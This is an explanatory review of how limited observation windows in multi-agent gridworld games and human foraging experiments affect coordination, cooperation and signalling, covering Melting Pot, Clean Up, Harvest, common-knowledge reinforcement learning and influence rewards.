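# Partial observability in multi-agent gridworlds and its effect on coordination and cooperation

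## What an agent in a gridworld can and cannot see

A gridworld is a simulated map of square cells on which agents move and act in discrete time steps. A cell may hold a wall, an apple, a patch of dirty water or an agent. At each step, every agent picks one of a few actions, such as stepping forward, turning left or firing a beam, and the program updates the map. The agents can be hand-written programs, learning algorithms, language models or people. Researchers use gridworlds to study how groups coordinate and share because a map includes distance, timing and who is nearby, which a table of payoffs leaves out.

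Each agent usually sees only part of the map at a given step. This part is called its observation window, and it moves with the agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a suite of more than 50 multi-agent games, and in every one of them the players see only such a window. An agent picking apples in one corner has to decide how many to take without knowing what the others are taking, or whether any apples remain elsewhere.

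### The formal model

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present actions, however the game got there. A toy example shows the parts. Take a grid of 5 × 5 cells with a red agent, a blue agent and one apple tree in the middle cell. Agents can walk under the tree but cannot share a cell. The game then consists of:

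- States, the complete descriptions of the world. There are 25 × 24 ways to place the two agents, and the tree either bears an apple or is bare, which makes 1,200 states.
- Actions, one set per agent. Here each agent can step in four directions, stay put or pick, so there are 36 joint actions.
- A transition function, which takes a state and a joint action and gives the probability of each possible next state. Say that a coin toss settles who gets a cell that both agents want, and that a bare tree grows a new apple with probability 0.1 per step.
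- An observation function, which takes a state and an agent and gives what that agent sees. Here it is the 3 × 3 block of cells around the agent.
- A reward function for each agent. Picking the apple pays 1 to the agent that picks it and nothing to the other.

When red is in the top left corner, five of its nine window cells fall off the map, so it sees four cells, including its own. If the other three are empty, blue may be in any of the 21 remaining cells, and the tree may or may not bear an apple. That makes 42 states that look the same to red. Rewards are also private, so when blue picks the apple, red receives 0 and isn't told that blue received 1.

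A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Each agent looks for a policy that maximizes its expected discounted return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is its own reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a reward now. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines the model this way for two players, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) defines it for any number. In both papers the agents are independent learners, meaning each trains on its own reward and shares no parameters with the others.

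A player can also be ignorant of the rules. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) distinguishes imperfect information, where each player knows something about the current state that the others do not, from incomplete information, where the rules are not common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on). Learning agents in these games typically face both, since nobody tells them the rules. A person who has read the instructions faces mostly imperfect information.

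### How much of the map a window covers

Leibo and colleagues gave their agents a window reaching 15 cells ahead and 10 to each side, or 16 × 21 cells counting the agent's own row and column. Perolat and colleagues used 20 × 21. Later windows are mostly smaller. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used 15 × 15 in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), and the standard in Melting Pot 2.0 is 11 × 11. Guo, Shi and colleagues kept the 11 × 11 window in *SocialJax* (2025), a much faster rebuild of nine such games, as did Guo, Fang and colleagues in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), where language models play. A two-player cooking game in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a 5 × 5 window, so a partner can drop out of view as soon as the two work in different parts of the kitchen.

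The number of cells an agent sees means little without the size of the map. Suppose a map is 25 cells wide and 18 high, or 450 cells in all, and an agent sees a 15 × 15 window centered on itself. In the middle of the map, it sees 225 cells, or half the map. The window reaches 7 cells in every direction, so an agent with fewer than 7 cells between it and an edge loses the part of the window that extends past the edge. In a corner, it sees only 8 × 8 = 64 cells, or 14% of the map. The whole window fits on the map at only 44 of the 450 positions. Averaged over all positions, the agent sees about 152 cells, or 34% of the map.

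When the window extends further forward than back, what an agent sees also depends on which way it faces. The window in Melting Pot 2.0 shows 9 rows ahead, 1 behind and 5 columns to either side. On the 29 × 30 map of Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game for sixteen players, it covers at most 121 of 870 cells, again 14%. An agent standing in a corner and facing the edge sees 2 × 6 = 12 cells. Turning around raises this to 10 × 6 = 60. Turning is itself an action, so looking around takes time that the agent could have spent eating.

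### What memory can restore

An agent can partly make up for a small window by remembering what it has seen. Suppose red saw the tree bare three steps ago and has since walked back to its corner. If nobody has picked there in the meantime, the tree now bears an apple with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A memoryless agent in the same corner can use only the four cells it currently sees. After 20 steps the probability is 88%, and red's old sighting is of little use. Blue can also make this estimate wrong at any time by picking an apple that red never sees. Memory is therefore much more reliable for walls and the route to the orchard than for anything that other agents keep changing.

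The agents in the studies by Leibo and colleagues and by Perolat and colleagues had no memory. A small neural network chose each action from the current window alone. The agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax* keep written notes, and the software around them lists where each agent last saw the others.

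How much memory helps depends on the task, and it often helps very little. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without memory on 37 cooperative scenarios under matched conditions. Only 43% of the scenarios needed memory for high returns. In the others, the current observation was enough, even though the agents formally saw only part of the state. Tessera and colleagues also found that hidden facts about the environment and hidden information held by teammates are separate sources of difficulty, and a task can have much of one and little of the other. The team shares a single reward in all their scenarios, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to agents with rival interests.

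### When the players want different things

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. The textbook version is a table with two choices, cooperate or defect, and four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues count such a table as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and there is at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R, exploiting a cooperator is better than mutual cooperation) or fear (P > S, being exploited is worse than mutual defection). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

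They objected that these tables treat cooperation as a single choice, when real cooperation takes many steps, comes in degrees, and goes on while each side has only partial information about the world and about what the other is doing. So they applied the inequalities to whole policies. In a sequential social dilemma, one set of policies counts as cooperative and another as defecting, and the long-run returns from playing them against each other satisfy the same inequalities.

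Leibo and colleagues built two gridworld games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both wolves are close by. The returns in both games can form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but enlarging the agents' neural networks increased defection in Gathering and reduced it in Wolfpack.

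In Gathering, defection depends on the other player because the shooter has to find and hit a moving target, while peaceful apple-picking hardly requires looking at anyone. In Wolfpack, cooperation depends on the other player. This suggests that a narrow window would discourage aggression in Gathering and teamwork in Wolfpack, but Leibo and colleagues kept the window fixed and did not test this.

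### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two games with more than two players have become standard. For larger groups, researchers replace the payoff table with a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of others who cooperate. R_c(n) and R_d(n) are the average returns of cooperators and defectors when n of the N players cooperate. Hughes and colleagues (2018) require that R_c(N) > R_d(0), so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and that R_c(N) > R_c(0), so that it also beats cooperating among defectors. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when few cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

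Clean Up is a public goods game, usually for five or seven players. Apples grow in an orchard and pay 1 each to whoever eats them. Waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. If f is the polluted share of the river, the chance that an apple appears in an empty spot is

P = α × (θ_d − f) / (θ_d − θ_r),

held between 0 and its maximum α. Growth stops when pollution reaches θ_d and runs at full speed when pollution is down to θ_r. In the 2018 version the river is full, and growth stops, once waste covers 40% of it. If full speed requires a spotless river, then 10% pollution leaves three quarters of the maximum growth and 30% leaves one quarter. That version also starts with a full river, so nobody eats until somebody cleans.

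Players clean with a short-range tool, so they have to leave the apples and can't eat while they clean. Everyone in the orchard benefits from the cleaning, which invites free-riding, or taking the benefit of a shared good without contributing to it. The Schelling diagram in *SocialJax* shows this incentive, called greed. Apples need at least three cleaners to grow, and once enough others are cleaning, a player does better by staying in the orchard.

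Commons Harvest, also called Harvest or the commons game, descends from a laboratory experiment with human harvesters. There is no river. Apples grow in patches, and an eaten apple grows back only if others remain close to it. The Melting Pot 2.0 rules are as follows, with the average wait worked out for a neighborhood that stays as it is:

| Apples within 2 cells | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
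|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Thinning a patch from three apples to one slows regrowth 25-fold, and eating the last apple stops regrowth there for the rest of the episode. A lone harvester has no reason to eat the last apple until the episode is nearly over, but when there are other players, they may eat any apple it leaves. The Schelling diagram in *SocialJax* shows that players in this game prefer to defect if some of the others do, an incentive known as fear. On the open map, one defector is enough to hurt everyone badly, because it takes the last apples that the others left.

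Two comparisons suggest that the small window is not the main reason groups fail in these games. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent learned to harvest sustainably, though on a small map. On a larger map, a group of learners did worse as it became more skilled. From about the 900th training episode, the agents stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been acting at random. Returns recovered later, mainly because the agents learned to shoot one another out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer harvesters at any moment.

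The comparison in *SocialJax* is cleaner because only the reward changes. Guo and colleagues trained learners with the same 11 × 11 window either on their own rewards or on the group's total. In Clean Up, the mean return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the common reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the corresponding returns were 67 and 420. Agents that see 121 cells can evidently keep a river clean when their interests coincide. The window's effect on agents with conflicting interests depends on what it hides.

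### Measuring how a group does

Because one agent's gain may be another's loss, a single agent's score says little about the group. The studies therefore report several measures.

Collective return is the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode, which some papers divide by the number of steps. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N the number of agents. It is 1 when all earn the same and 1/N when one agent takes everything. For two agents earning 8 and 2 it is 0.7. Sustainability is the average time step at which rewards arrive. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests steadily scores about 500, and a group that eats everything in the first 100 steps scores below 100. For Clean Up, researchers also count the waste cells that each player clears.

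Each measure can mislead when read alone. Equality can be high when every agent eats almost nothing, and Guo and colleagues warn in *OpenSocialJax* that the Gini coefficient becomes unreliable when the agents eat few apples. Plentiful apples don't prove success either. In *SocialJax*, agents trained to care only about others sometimes left apples uneaten for one another, and the collective return dropped.

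### What a window can hide

Shrinking an agent's observation window hides several things at once, so an experiment that varies only the window's size cannot show which of them mattered. It helps to distinguish five of them.

An agent may not be able to see the state of the shared resource. A player in the orchard may not see the river and notices only that apples are getting scarce. Limited sight can also protect the resource. In a version of Commons Harvest with two walled rooms, a lone defector who has emptied one room must find the entrance to the other before harvesting there, and it takes more than one defector to do severe damage.

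In Clean Up, an agent can know exactly how dirty the river is and still not know whether anyone else is cleaning it. This most affects conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as others appear to do so. Melting Pot 2.0 includes scripted players of this kind for Clean Up. One cleans when at least two others are cleaning, and another waits for three. Acts can also leave visible traces. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player's figure takes on the color of the berry it last planted, so players who were not nearby at the time can often still tell what it planted.

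An agent can see an act without knowing who did it. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, each player sees itself as blue and all the others as red, so it cannot tell the others apart even when they are inside its observation window. Players who cannot tell each other apart cannot keep track of who has cleaned and who has not. Hughes and colleagues varied this in 2025 by giving players either distinct colors or the same one.

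In the formal model, each agent receives only its own reward and by default cannot see the other players' rewards. This makes no difference for many agents, but inequity-averse agents are penalized for earning much more or less than the others, so the 2018 study had to show its agents a running record of everyone's rewards.

Last, an agent may not know whether another agent is watching it. If all windows are squares of the same size centered on their owners, any agent I can see can also see me. With forward-facing windows, sight need not be mutual. In Melting Pot 2.0, an agent standing four cells behind another and facing the same way can see it, but the agent in front sees only one row behind itself. The agent in front may be cleaning the river while a potential partner watches, or free-riding while an agent with a beam watches, and its own window looks the same as if it were alone.

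## Simulated teams and human foragers who must spread out over targets

A group can do badly even when its members have no reason to exploit one another. If two agents walk to the same apple, one of them wastes the trip, and the group eats less than if they had split up. The agents have to pick different targets without talking. Experiments with simulated teams and with people have found mixed results on whether seeing one another helps them do this.

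### Four agents and four targets

McDonald, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Multi-Agent Specialization and Coordination in a Gridworld Task*, gave four simulated agents four colored targets on an 11 × 11 grid with walls. An episode lasts at most 31 steps. The penalty is 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for bumping into a wall or another agent. If two agents try to enter the same cell, the program lets one in at random, and the other receives the 0.05 penalty and stays where it is. An agent that reaches a target collects the reward and stays there until the episode ends, so each target has room for only one agent. All four can succeed if they choose different targets. If each chose independently and at random, they would all choose different targets in 24 of 256 cases, or about 9%.

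The agents use Instance-Based Learning, a model of how people decide from experience. An agent stores each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome. Before moving, it recalls what followed each possible action in the same situation and takes a weighted average of the outcomes. The weight of outcome i depends on its activation,

Aᵢ = ln(Σ (t − t′)⁻ᵈ) + noise,

where t is the present, the sum runs over the past times t′ at which the agent met that outcome, and d sets how fast memories fade. The weight itself is exp(Aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/τ), where a small τ lets the strongest memories dominate. Suppose that going right from some cell led to a reward of 1 four steps ago and nine steps ago, and to 0 one step ago. With d = 0.5, τ = 0.35 and no noise, the outcome 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and the outcome 0 gets 0.63. The agent therefore values going right at 0.37, although it paid off two times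 out of three.

McDonald and colleagues varied three things to make eight conditions. Either all targets were worth 1, or one was worth much more than the rest, which brings back some conflict of interest because every agent would prefer that one. The agents started each episode either together or in separate cells. Each agent saw either no other agents or only those in the 3 × 3 block of cells around it. In both cases, an agent knew its own coordinates but did not see walls or targets, so it had to learn from experience where each move led. The wider view therefore added only the positions of nearby teammates.

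Each team played 1,000 episodes on each of 11 maps. Efficiency is the reward divided by the total penalty for the steps taken, so an agent that takes 8 steps to reach a target worth 1 scores 12.5, and one that takes 25 steps scores 4. Coordination is the share of episodes in which all four agents reach a target. Specialization is high when an agent keeps reaching the same target.

The wider view raised efficiency only when the agents started in separate cells, though McDonald and colleagues had expected it to improve coordination. When the agents started together, those that could see their neighbors coordinated worse than those that saw nobody, especially if one target was worth much more than the others. Teams that started together and saw nobody learned to coordinate fastest and specialized most.

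The proposed explanation is that these teams settled into fixed roles. An agent that always goes to the green target doesn't need to know where the others are, as long as they have learned to go elsewhere. Starting all four agents in the same cell encourages this, because they then have the same nearest target and cannot all go there. Agents with separate starting cells are more likely to head for the closest target, which kept changing because they rotated through the cells. McDonald and colleagues plot one such agent, which went to many different targets and often reached none. Seeing its neighbors can save such an agent some steps, because it can turn away when it finds a teammate at its target.

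Seeing teammates also makes learning harder. For an agent that sees nobody, each cell is one situation. With the 3 × 3 view, each of three teammates may be out of sight or in one of eight neighboring cells, so each cell can be up to 529 different situations if no two agents share a cell. Most of these will rarely occur, but the equations don't let an agent use a memory from one situation in another. An agent that has learned the way to the green target with no teammate in view must learn it again when a teammate is on its left. Its teammates also change course in response to what they see, so a detour that worked in one episode may cause a collision in the next.

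This account is plausible but untested. McDonald and colleagues could have tested its two parts separately by giving some agents an extra observation, such as a random number, that enlarges the set of situations without revealing anything about teammates. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the number of situations alone explains the result. Its reinforcement learners became more specialized as the state space grew, even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient. In the four-target game, agents specialized less when the set of situations was larger. The learning methods differ, but the comparison suggests that the content of the extra observations matters.

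The 3 × 3 view is also so small that it shows an agent who is in its way but hardly anything about where the others are heading. The experiment does not show how a 7 × 7 view would change the results. The results are averages without statistical tests, and McDonald and colleagues offer them as predictions about people. People may cope better, since they can tell that the route to the green target is the same no matter who is nearby. They can also find roles without discussing them. In a two-person game in *Self-organized division of cognitive labor*, most pairs ended up dividing the work efficiently although they could not negotiate, and players tended to favor divisions that stood out as natural.

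### Dividing people between two pools of food

When several people can feed at the same target, they have to settle how many go to each one. In *The Distribution of People to Resources in a Networked Multi-player Environment*, Goldstone and Ashpole put 166 students, in eight groups of 12 to 28, on a shared 80 × 80 grid. Each student steered a dot with the arrow keys and ate a piece of food by stepping on it first. Each piece counted as a ticket in a $10 lottery. The food fell in two pools whose locations the students had to discover, and one pool received 50%, 65% or 80% of it. Students could share a cell, so nobody could block anyone else. In half of the five-minute sessions, students saw all the food and all the other players. In the other half, they saw only themselves and the food they had just eaten.

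The benchmark for these experiments is what biologists call the ideal free distribution, in which everyone earns the same. It assumes that foragers know how much food each place offers and can move freely. Food arrived at a rate of one piece per person every four seconds, so a group of 20 received five pieces per second. With an 80/20 split, four of these fell in the rich pool and one in the poor pool. If 10 people foraged in each, those in the rich pool would earn four times as much, and people in the poor pool would gain by moving. With 16 in the rich pool and 4 in the poor pool, everyone gets a piece every four seconds, and nobody gains by moving.

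The students came close to the benchmark within about 40 seconds, even when they saw almost nothing, but too few of them went to the rich pool. In the 80/20 sessions, 74.8% of them were there under full view and 72.2% when food and people were hidden. If they ate all the food that fell, students in the rich pool earned on average about 35% more than those in the poor pool under full view, and 54% more when food and people were hidden.

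This small advantage of full view disappeared when Roberts and Goldstone reanalyzed the data in *EPICURE* (2006). They left out students who had spent more than a third of a session outside both pools, presumably because those students were ignoring the instructions. The rich pool's share was then 74.6% under full view and 74.7% with everything hidden. Goldstone and Ashpole had also found that with everything hidden, crowds surged from one pool to the other and back about every 50 seconds, and they suggested that people were leaving a crowded pool without seeing that others were leaving too. With the same students left out, these swings were no larger than in the other conditions.

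In those sessions, students saw both the food and the other players or neither. Goldstone, Ashpole and Roberts (2005), in *Knowledge of resources and competitors in human foraging*, showed people one without the other, and here sight made a clear difference. The four combinations gave these results when one pool was richer:

| | Other people visible | Other people hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Food visible | Rich pool underused | Rich pool overused |
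| Food hidden | Rich pool underused | Rich pool underused |

Overuse of the rich pool is rare in foraging experiments. It probably happened here because people could see food appearing faster in that pool but could not see how many others were already collecting it. When people could see their competitors, the crowd deterred them.

When people can see each other but not the food, a crowd may mean that food is nearby or that others are about to eat it. Because people underused the rich pool, Goldstone and colleagues concluded that crowds mainly deter foragers. Roberts and Goldstone later argued that a crowd's effect depends on what a forager already knows. To match the human data in a simulation of the experiment, they had to make crowds repel agents that saw the food and attract agents that did not. A simulated agent that has found nothing yet goes where the others are, but once it has eaten,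 it relies mostly on its own experience. The direct evidence that people do this is weak. In the first 50 seconds with hidden food, 54.9% of people were in the rich pool when they could see one another and 52.0% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People's underuse of the rich pool under full view is also surprising, because they could see everything they needed. Roberts and Goldstone attribute this to the layout. The rich pool received four times as much food as the poor one but covered the same area, and most of the food fell near the center. A few quick foragers could pick up most of it soon after it landed, leaving little for anyone who joined them. When Roberts and Goldstone simulated two larger pools of 1,024 cells each, with the food spread evenly, the agents split almost exactly 80/20. If this explanation is right, underuse under full view mostly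 makes earnings unequal. The group loses little food, because someone eats nearly all of it anyway.

Hiding the food also causes a problem because the few who find the center of a pool early eat the food that would have shown the others where it is. In the simulation with everything hidden, going from 10 agents to 30 without adding food cut the rich pool's share from 81% to 63%. With everything visible, it fell only from 77% to 74%. So although seeing everything made little difference to groups of about 20, it may matter more when many foragers compete for little food. People again underused the rich pool in *Sub-optimalities in group foraging and resource competition* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2009), a follow-up that tested three pools, penalties for travel and pools of different sizes.

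### Watching others takes time

The students under full view could see everyone without doing anything, but a person with a limited view has to turn toward the others, and usually away from something else. In *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, Wu, Deffner and colleagues (2025) studied this with 128 people in the video game Minecraft. Groups of four searched a field of 20 × 20 blocks for two minutes at a time. A quarter of the blocks contained a reward, and breaking a block took 2.25 seconds. Each player's view was 108.5 degrees wide. Whenever someone found a reward, any player facing that way could see a blue splash. In half of the rounds the rewards lay in clusters, so a splash was a good clue to where others were. In the other half they lay at random, and the splashes were no help in finding more. Everyone also played rounds alone.

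Wu and colleagues reconstructed what was on each player's screen 20 times per second. In the clustered rounds, players who had recently found little had more of the others in view over the next few seconds, and players with more people in view found fewer rewards one to two seconds later. Players' choice of the next block depended strongly on where they had seen someone succeed, and hardly at all on where they had seen someone fail. Others soon gathered near a successful player, and this closeness was followed by lower rewards, probably because the players had emptied the cluster between them.

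Groups found rewards no faster than lone players, after a correction for how quickly four people use up a field. The benefit of clues from other players seems to have been roughly canceled out by competition with them. Some individuals did gain from being in a group. In the clustered rounds, the best performers tended to be those who relied more on successful players the longer they went without a reward. In the random rounds, players kept farther apart than they would have by chance and had fewer of the others in view. They still drifted somewhat toward successful players, though this could not help them.

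These findings show how people use a limited view, but not how much the limit hurts their performance, because Wu and colleagues never widened it. The link between watching others and doing worse is also only a correlation, and people may not pay attention to everyone on their screen. *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, which is based on a similar game, reports that people relied more on others when resources were hard to find but rich, and that rewarding the whole group curbed excessive reliance.

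What people can learn by watching each other also depends on whether success is visible, as it was in Minecraft, where a splash marked it. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues (2026) varied whether players could see each other's earnings. In their game, 621 people, alone or in groups of five, followed an invisible moving target from a first-person view and earned more the closer they were to its center. Several could follow it at once, so they had no need to spread out. When a colored sign above each player showed how much that player was earning, people in groups beat lone players by about 5,200 points with a slow target and 1,700 with a fast one. Without the signs, players could still tell a little about how others were doing from the way they moved, but they often followed someone who was no closer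 to the target than they were. People in these groups did not reliably beat lone players with a slow target, and scored about 800 points less than them with a fast one.

### What agents with overlapping windows know together

Two agents can see the same things and still fail to coordinate. Suppose both see an apple on the left and an apple on the right. If they follow the rule that whoever stands farther left takes the left apple, they split up without signaling. But this works only if the apples and the agents' positions are common knowledge, meaning that each agent sees them, knows that the other sees them, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

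Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when sight alone provides this. Let Mᵃ be the set of things that agent a sees. For a group G, the common knowledge is

- the intersection of the sets Mᵃ, meaning everything that all members see, if every member sees every other member;
- nothing at all, if even one member fails to see another.

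The result assumes that agents see accurately, that each knows how far the others can see, and that an agent who sees both a teammate and an object can work out whether the teammate sees the object. The last assumption could fail if a wall blocks the view.

Take two agents with 7 × 7 windows centered on themselves, standing in the same row. If they are two cells apart, with one cell between them, their windows overlap in 5 columns of 7 cells, or 35 cells. Each agent is inside the other's window, so the contents of all 35 cells are common knowledge. Moving them farther apart has a sudden effect:

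| Distance | Cells that both see | Do they see each other? | Cells that are common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | Yes | 35 |
| 3 | 28 | Yes | 28 |
| 4 | 21 | No | 0 |

When two agents are four cells apart, both can see an apple in the overlap of their views, but neither knows that the other is there. Common knowledge is even harder to establish in larger groups. If three agents stand in a row, spaced three cells apart, the middle one shares 28 cells of common knowledge with each neighbor, but the three have no common knowledge as a group because the outer two cannot see each other.

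With forward-facing windows, one agent can see another without being seen, so the two can lack common knowledge even at close range. Suppose a 7 × 7 window covers five rows ahead of the agent, one row behind it and three columns to either side. If two agents face north and one stands two cells behind the other, their windows overlap in 35 cells. None of these cells is common knowledge, because the front agent cannot see the rear one. If the front agent turns around, the windows again overlap in 35 cells, but now each agent sees the other. If each can also tell which way the other is facing, all 35 cells become common knowledge.

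Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also showed that common knowledge can improve agents' performance even when each agent sees no more than before. In a simple game, a coin toss chose one of two payoff tables, and each of two agents observed which one in 75% of the rounds. The experimenters kept this figure fixed and varied how often the observation was common knowledge. Independent learners did equally well throughout because they had no way to use common knowledge. A new algorithm, which lets a pair choose a joint action based on their common knowledge or act separately, did better the more common knowledge there was. It also beat a closely matched algorithm without this ability in three battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, where units see everything within a fixed radius. The agents in all these tests shared a single reward and trained together, so they had no reason to mislead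 one another.

Two agents can still spread out when only one can see the other. The rear agent can wait to see which apple the front agent goes for and take the other one. This works as long as the front agent acts as if it were alone, and the rear agent does all the adjusting. Something similar may have happened in the Minecraft field, where the players who spent the most time in others' view tended to have the fewest others in view. This imbalance was strongest when groups searched for clustered rewards.

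## Agents whose movements reveal what others cannot see

An agent can learn about things outside its view by watching a neighbor move. If a neighbor that has been standing still sets off, it may have seen an apple that lies outside the agent's window. This works only if the neighbor stays still when there are no apples. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in Clean Up that moved only when it was going after an apple. The agent had earned an extra reward for changing what other agents did, but nobody had trained it to signal.

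### The influence reward

Five agents played Clean Up or Harvest, each with its own neural network and a memory of earlier steps. Call an agent that earns the extra reward k, and one of its neighbors j. At each step, k receives

r = αe + βc,

where e is its reward from the game, c measures its influence, and α and β are weights. Jaques and colleagues compute c as follows:

- Take the probabilities of j's possible actions given what k actually did, p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), where sⱼ is what j observes.
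- Replace k's action with others that k might have taken, and work out j's probabilities in each case. Average them, weighting each case by how likely k was to act that way. The result, p(aⱼ | sⱼ), describes what j would do if it took no account of k.
- Measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) log [p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) / p(aⱼ | sⱼ)], where the sum runs over j's actions.

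If k has several neighbors, the program adds up the divergences. Everything else about j's situation, including its memory, stays fixed, so any difference must come from k's action. The calculation also requires j to receive k's action before choosing its own, so in the basic version the influencers act first in each step and the program passes their actions to the other agents.

For an example with two actions each, suppose that k either moves or stays still, while j, who is at the river, either walks to the orchard or keeps cleaning:

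| | Chance that j walks | Chance that j cleans | Influence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| k moves (20% of the time) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.32 bits |
| k stays still (80% of the time) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.12 bits |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.36 bits |

The average chance that j walks is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. When k moves, its influence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.74) = 1.32 bits. Agent k earns much less by staying still because it usually does so, and j's average behavior is therefore close to how j acts when k stays still. The average influence across k's actions is 0.36 bits, which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, or how much one action reveals about the other.

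If k moved all the time, j's average behavior would equal its response to movement, and c would be zero. Moving at random wouldn't help k for long either, because a neighbor trying to collect apples gains nothing by responding to random movements. To keep earning the reward from such a neighbor, k has to act on information that the neighbor can use and doesn't already have.

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in a small game in which one agent could either free another agent trapped in a box or eat from an endless supply of apples. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, while agents without it never did.

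### The agent that moved only for apples

In the Clean Up episode that Jaques and colleagues describe, one purple agent received the influence reward. It crossed the map only to pursue apples and otherwise stayed still, while the others moved at random as they waited for apples to grow. At one moment of high influence, the purple agent headed for an apple outside a yellow agent's field of view, and the yellow agent's action probabilities changed. At another, a magenta agent had been cleaning the river and could not see whether any apples had grown. The purple agent could see the whole apple patch and turned left instead of going there, indicating to the magenta agent that no apples were available yet.

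This information is valuable because the window is small. Suppose an apple is waiting for j in the orchard with 30% probability, and the trip there takes time worth 0.4 apples. Without any information, going would gain j 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 apples on average, so j should stay, and it will miss any apple that is there. If k's movements reveal exactly when an apple is waiting, j can go only then and gain 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 apples on average. An agent that saw the whole map would gain the same 0.18 without watching k. It might still react to k's movements, for example because k was about to take the apple, but it would no longer learn from them where apples are. Jaques and colleagues did not test the reward under full view, which would have shown how much of its benefit depends on the window.

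The purple agent was not especially cooperative. It reportedly spent its time standing still or fetching apples, so it probably did little cleaning. Its signals helped the cleaners time their trips, but also benefited the purple agent by keeping the cleaners at the river when the orchard was empty.

A single episode shows that this behavior can arise. Jaques and colleagues looked for such moments in high-scoring runs and report a similar effect in Harvest, but they don't measure how often it happened or how much it added to the return. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, separates positive signaling, where an agent's signals carry information about what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the signals change what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) warns that common measures of signaling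 don't establish listening, and recommends intervening on the signal to see what changes.

The evidence for listening is fairly good here, because the influence reward is computed by swapping k's action and checking how j's response changes. It is less clear why the neighbors responded. In the best Clean Up setting, the influenced agents also received the influence reward, so responding to the purple agent could earn them reward even if its movements carried no information about apples. One could test this by making the purple agent set off when the orchard is empty and counting how often the cleaners still leave the river.

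A second experiment by Jaques and colleagues avoids this problem. Agents sent one of a few symbols at each step, and the influence reward applied only to the choice of symbol. Agents chose their movements only to earn rewards from the game, so they had no reason to act on useless messages. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that the messages were useful, although agents that learn well might both respond more to messages and earn more.

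### Being told more and being rewarded for influence

Agents in the basic version had two advantages over standard ones. Some earned the influence reward, and agents were also shown what others were doing, even outside their windows. To separate the effects of the two, Jaques and colleagues trained "visible actions" agents, which received the same information but no influence reward. They ran each version with five random seeds at its best settings and plotted 99.5% confidence intervals.

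In both games, knowing the others' actions helped somewhat, and the influence reward eventually raised the collective return significantly further. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues judged the reward essential for any reasonable learning. They show the visible-actions results only as curves, but give final collective returns for the other versions:

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 89 | 485 |
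| Inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, decentralized version | 392 | 588 |

Agents with the basic influence reward earned more than twice the return of standard agents in both games. No version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in both games, but inequity-averse agents had to see one another's rewards, while influence agents did not have to.

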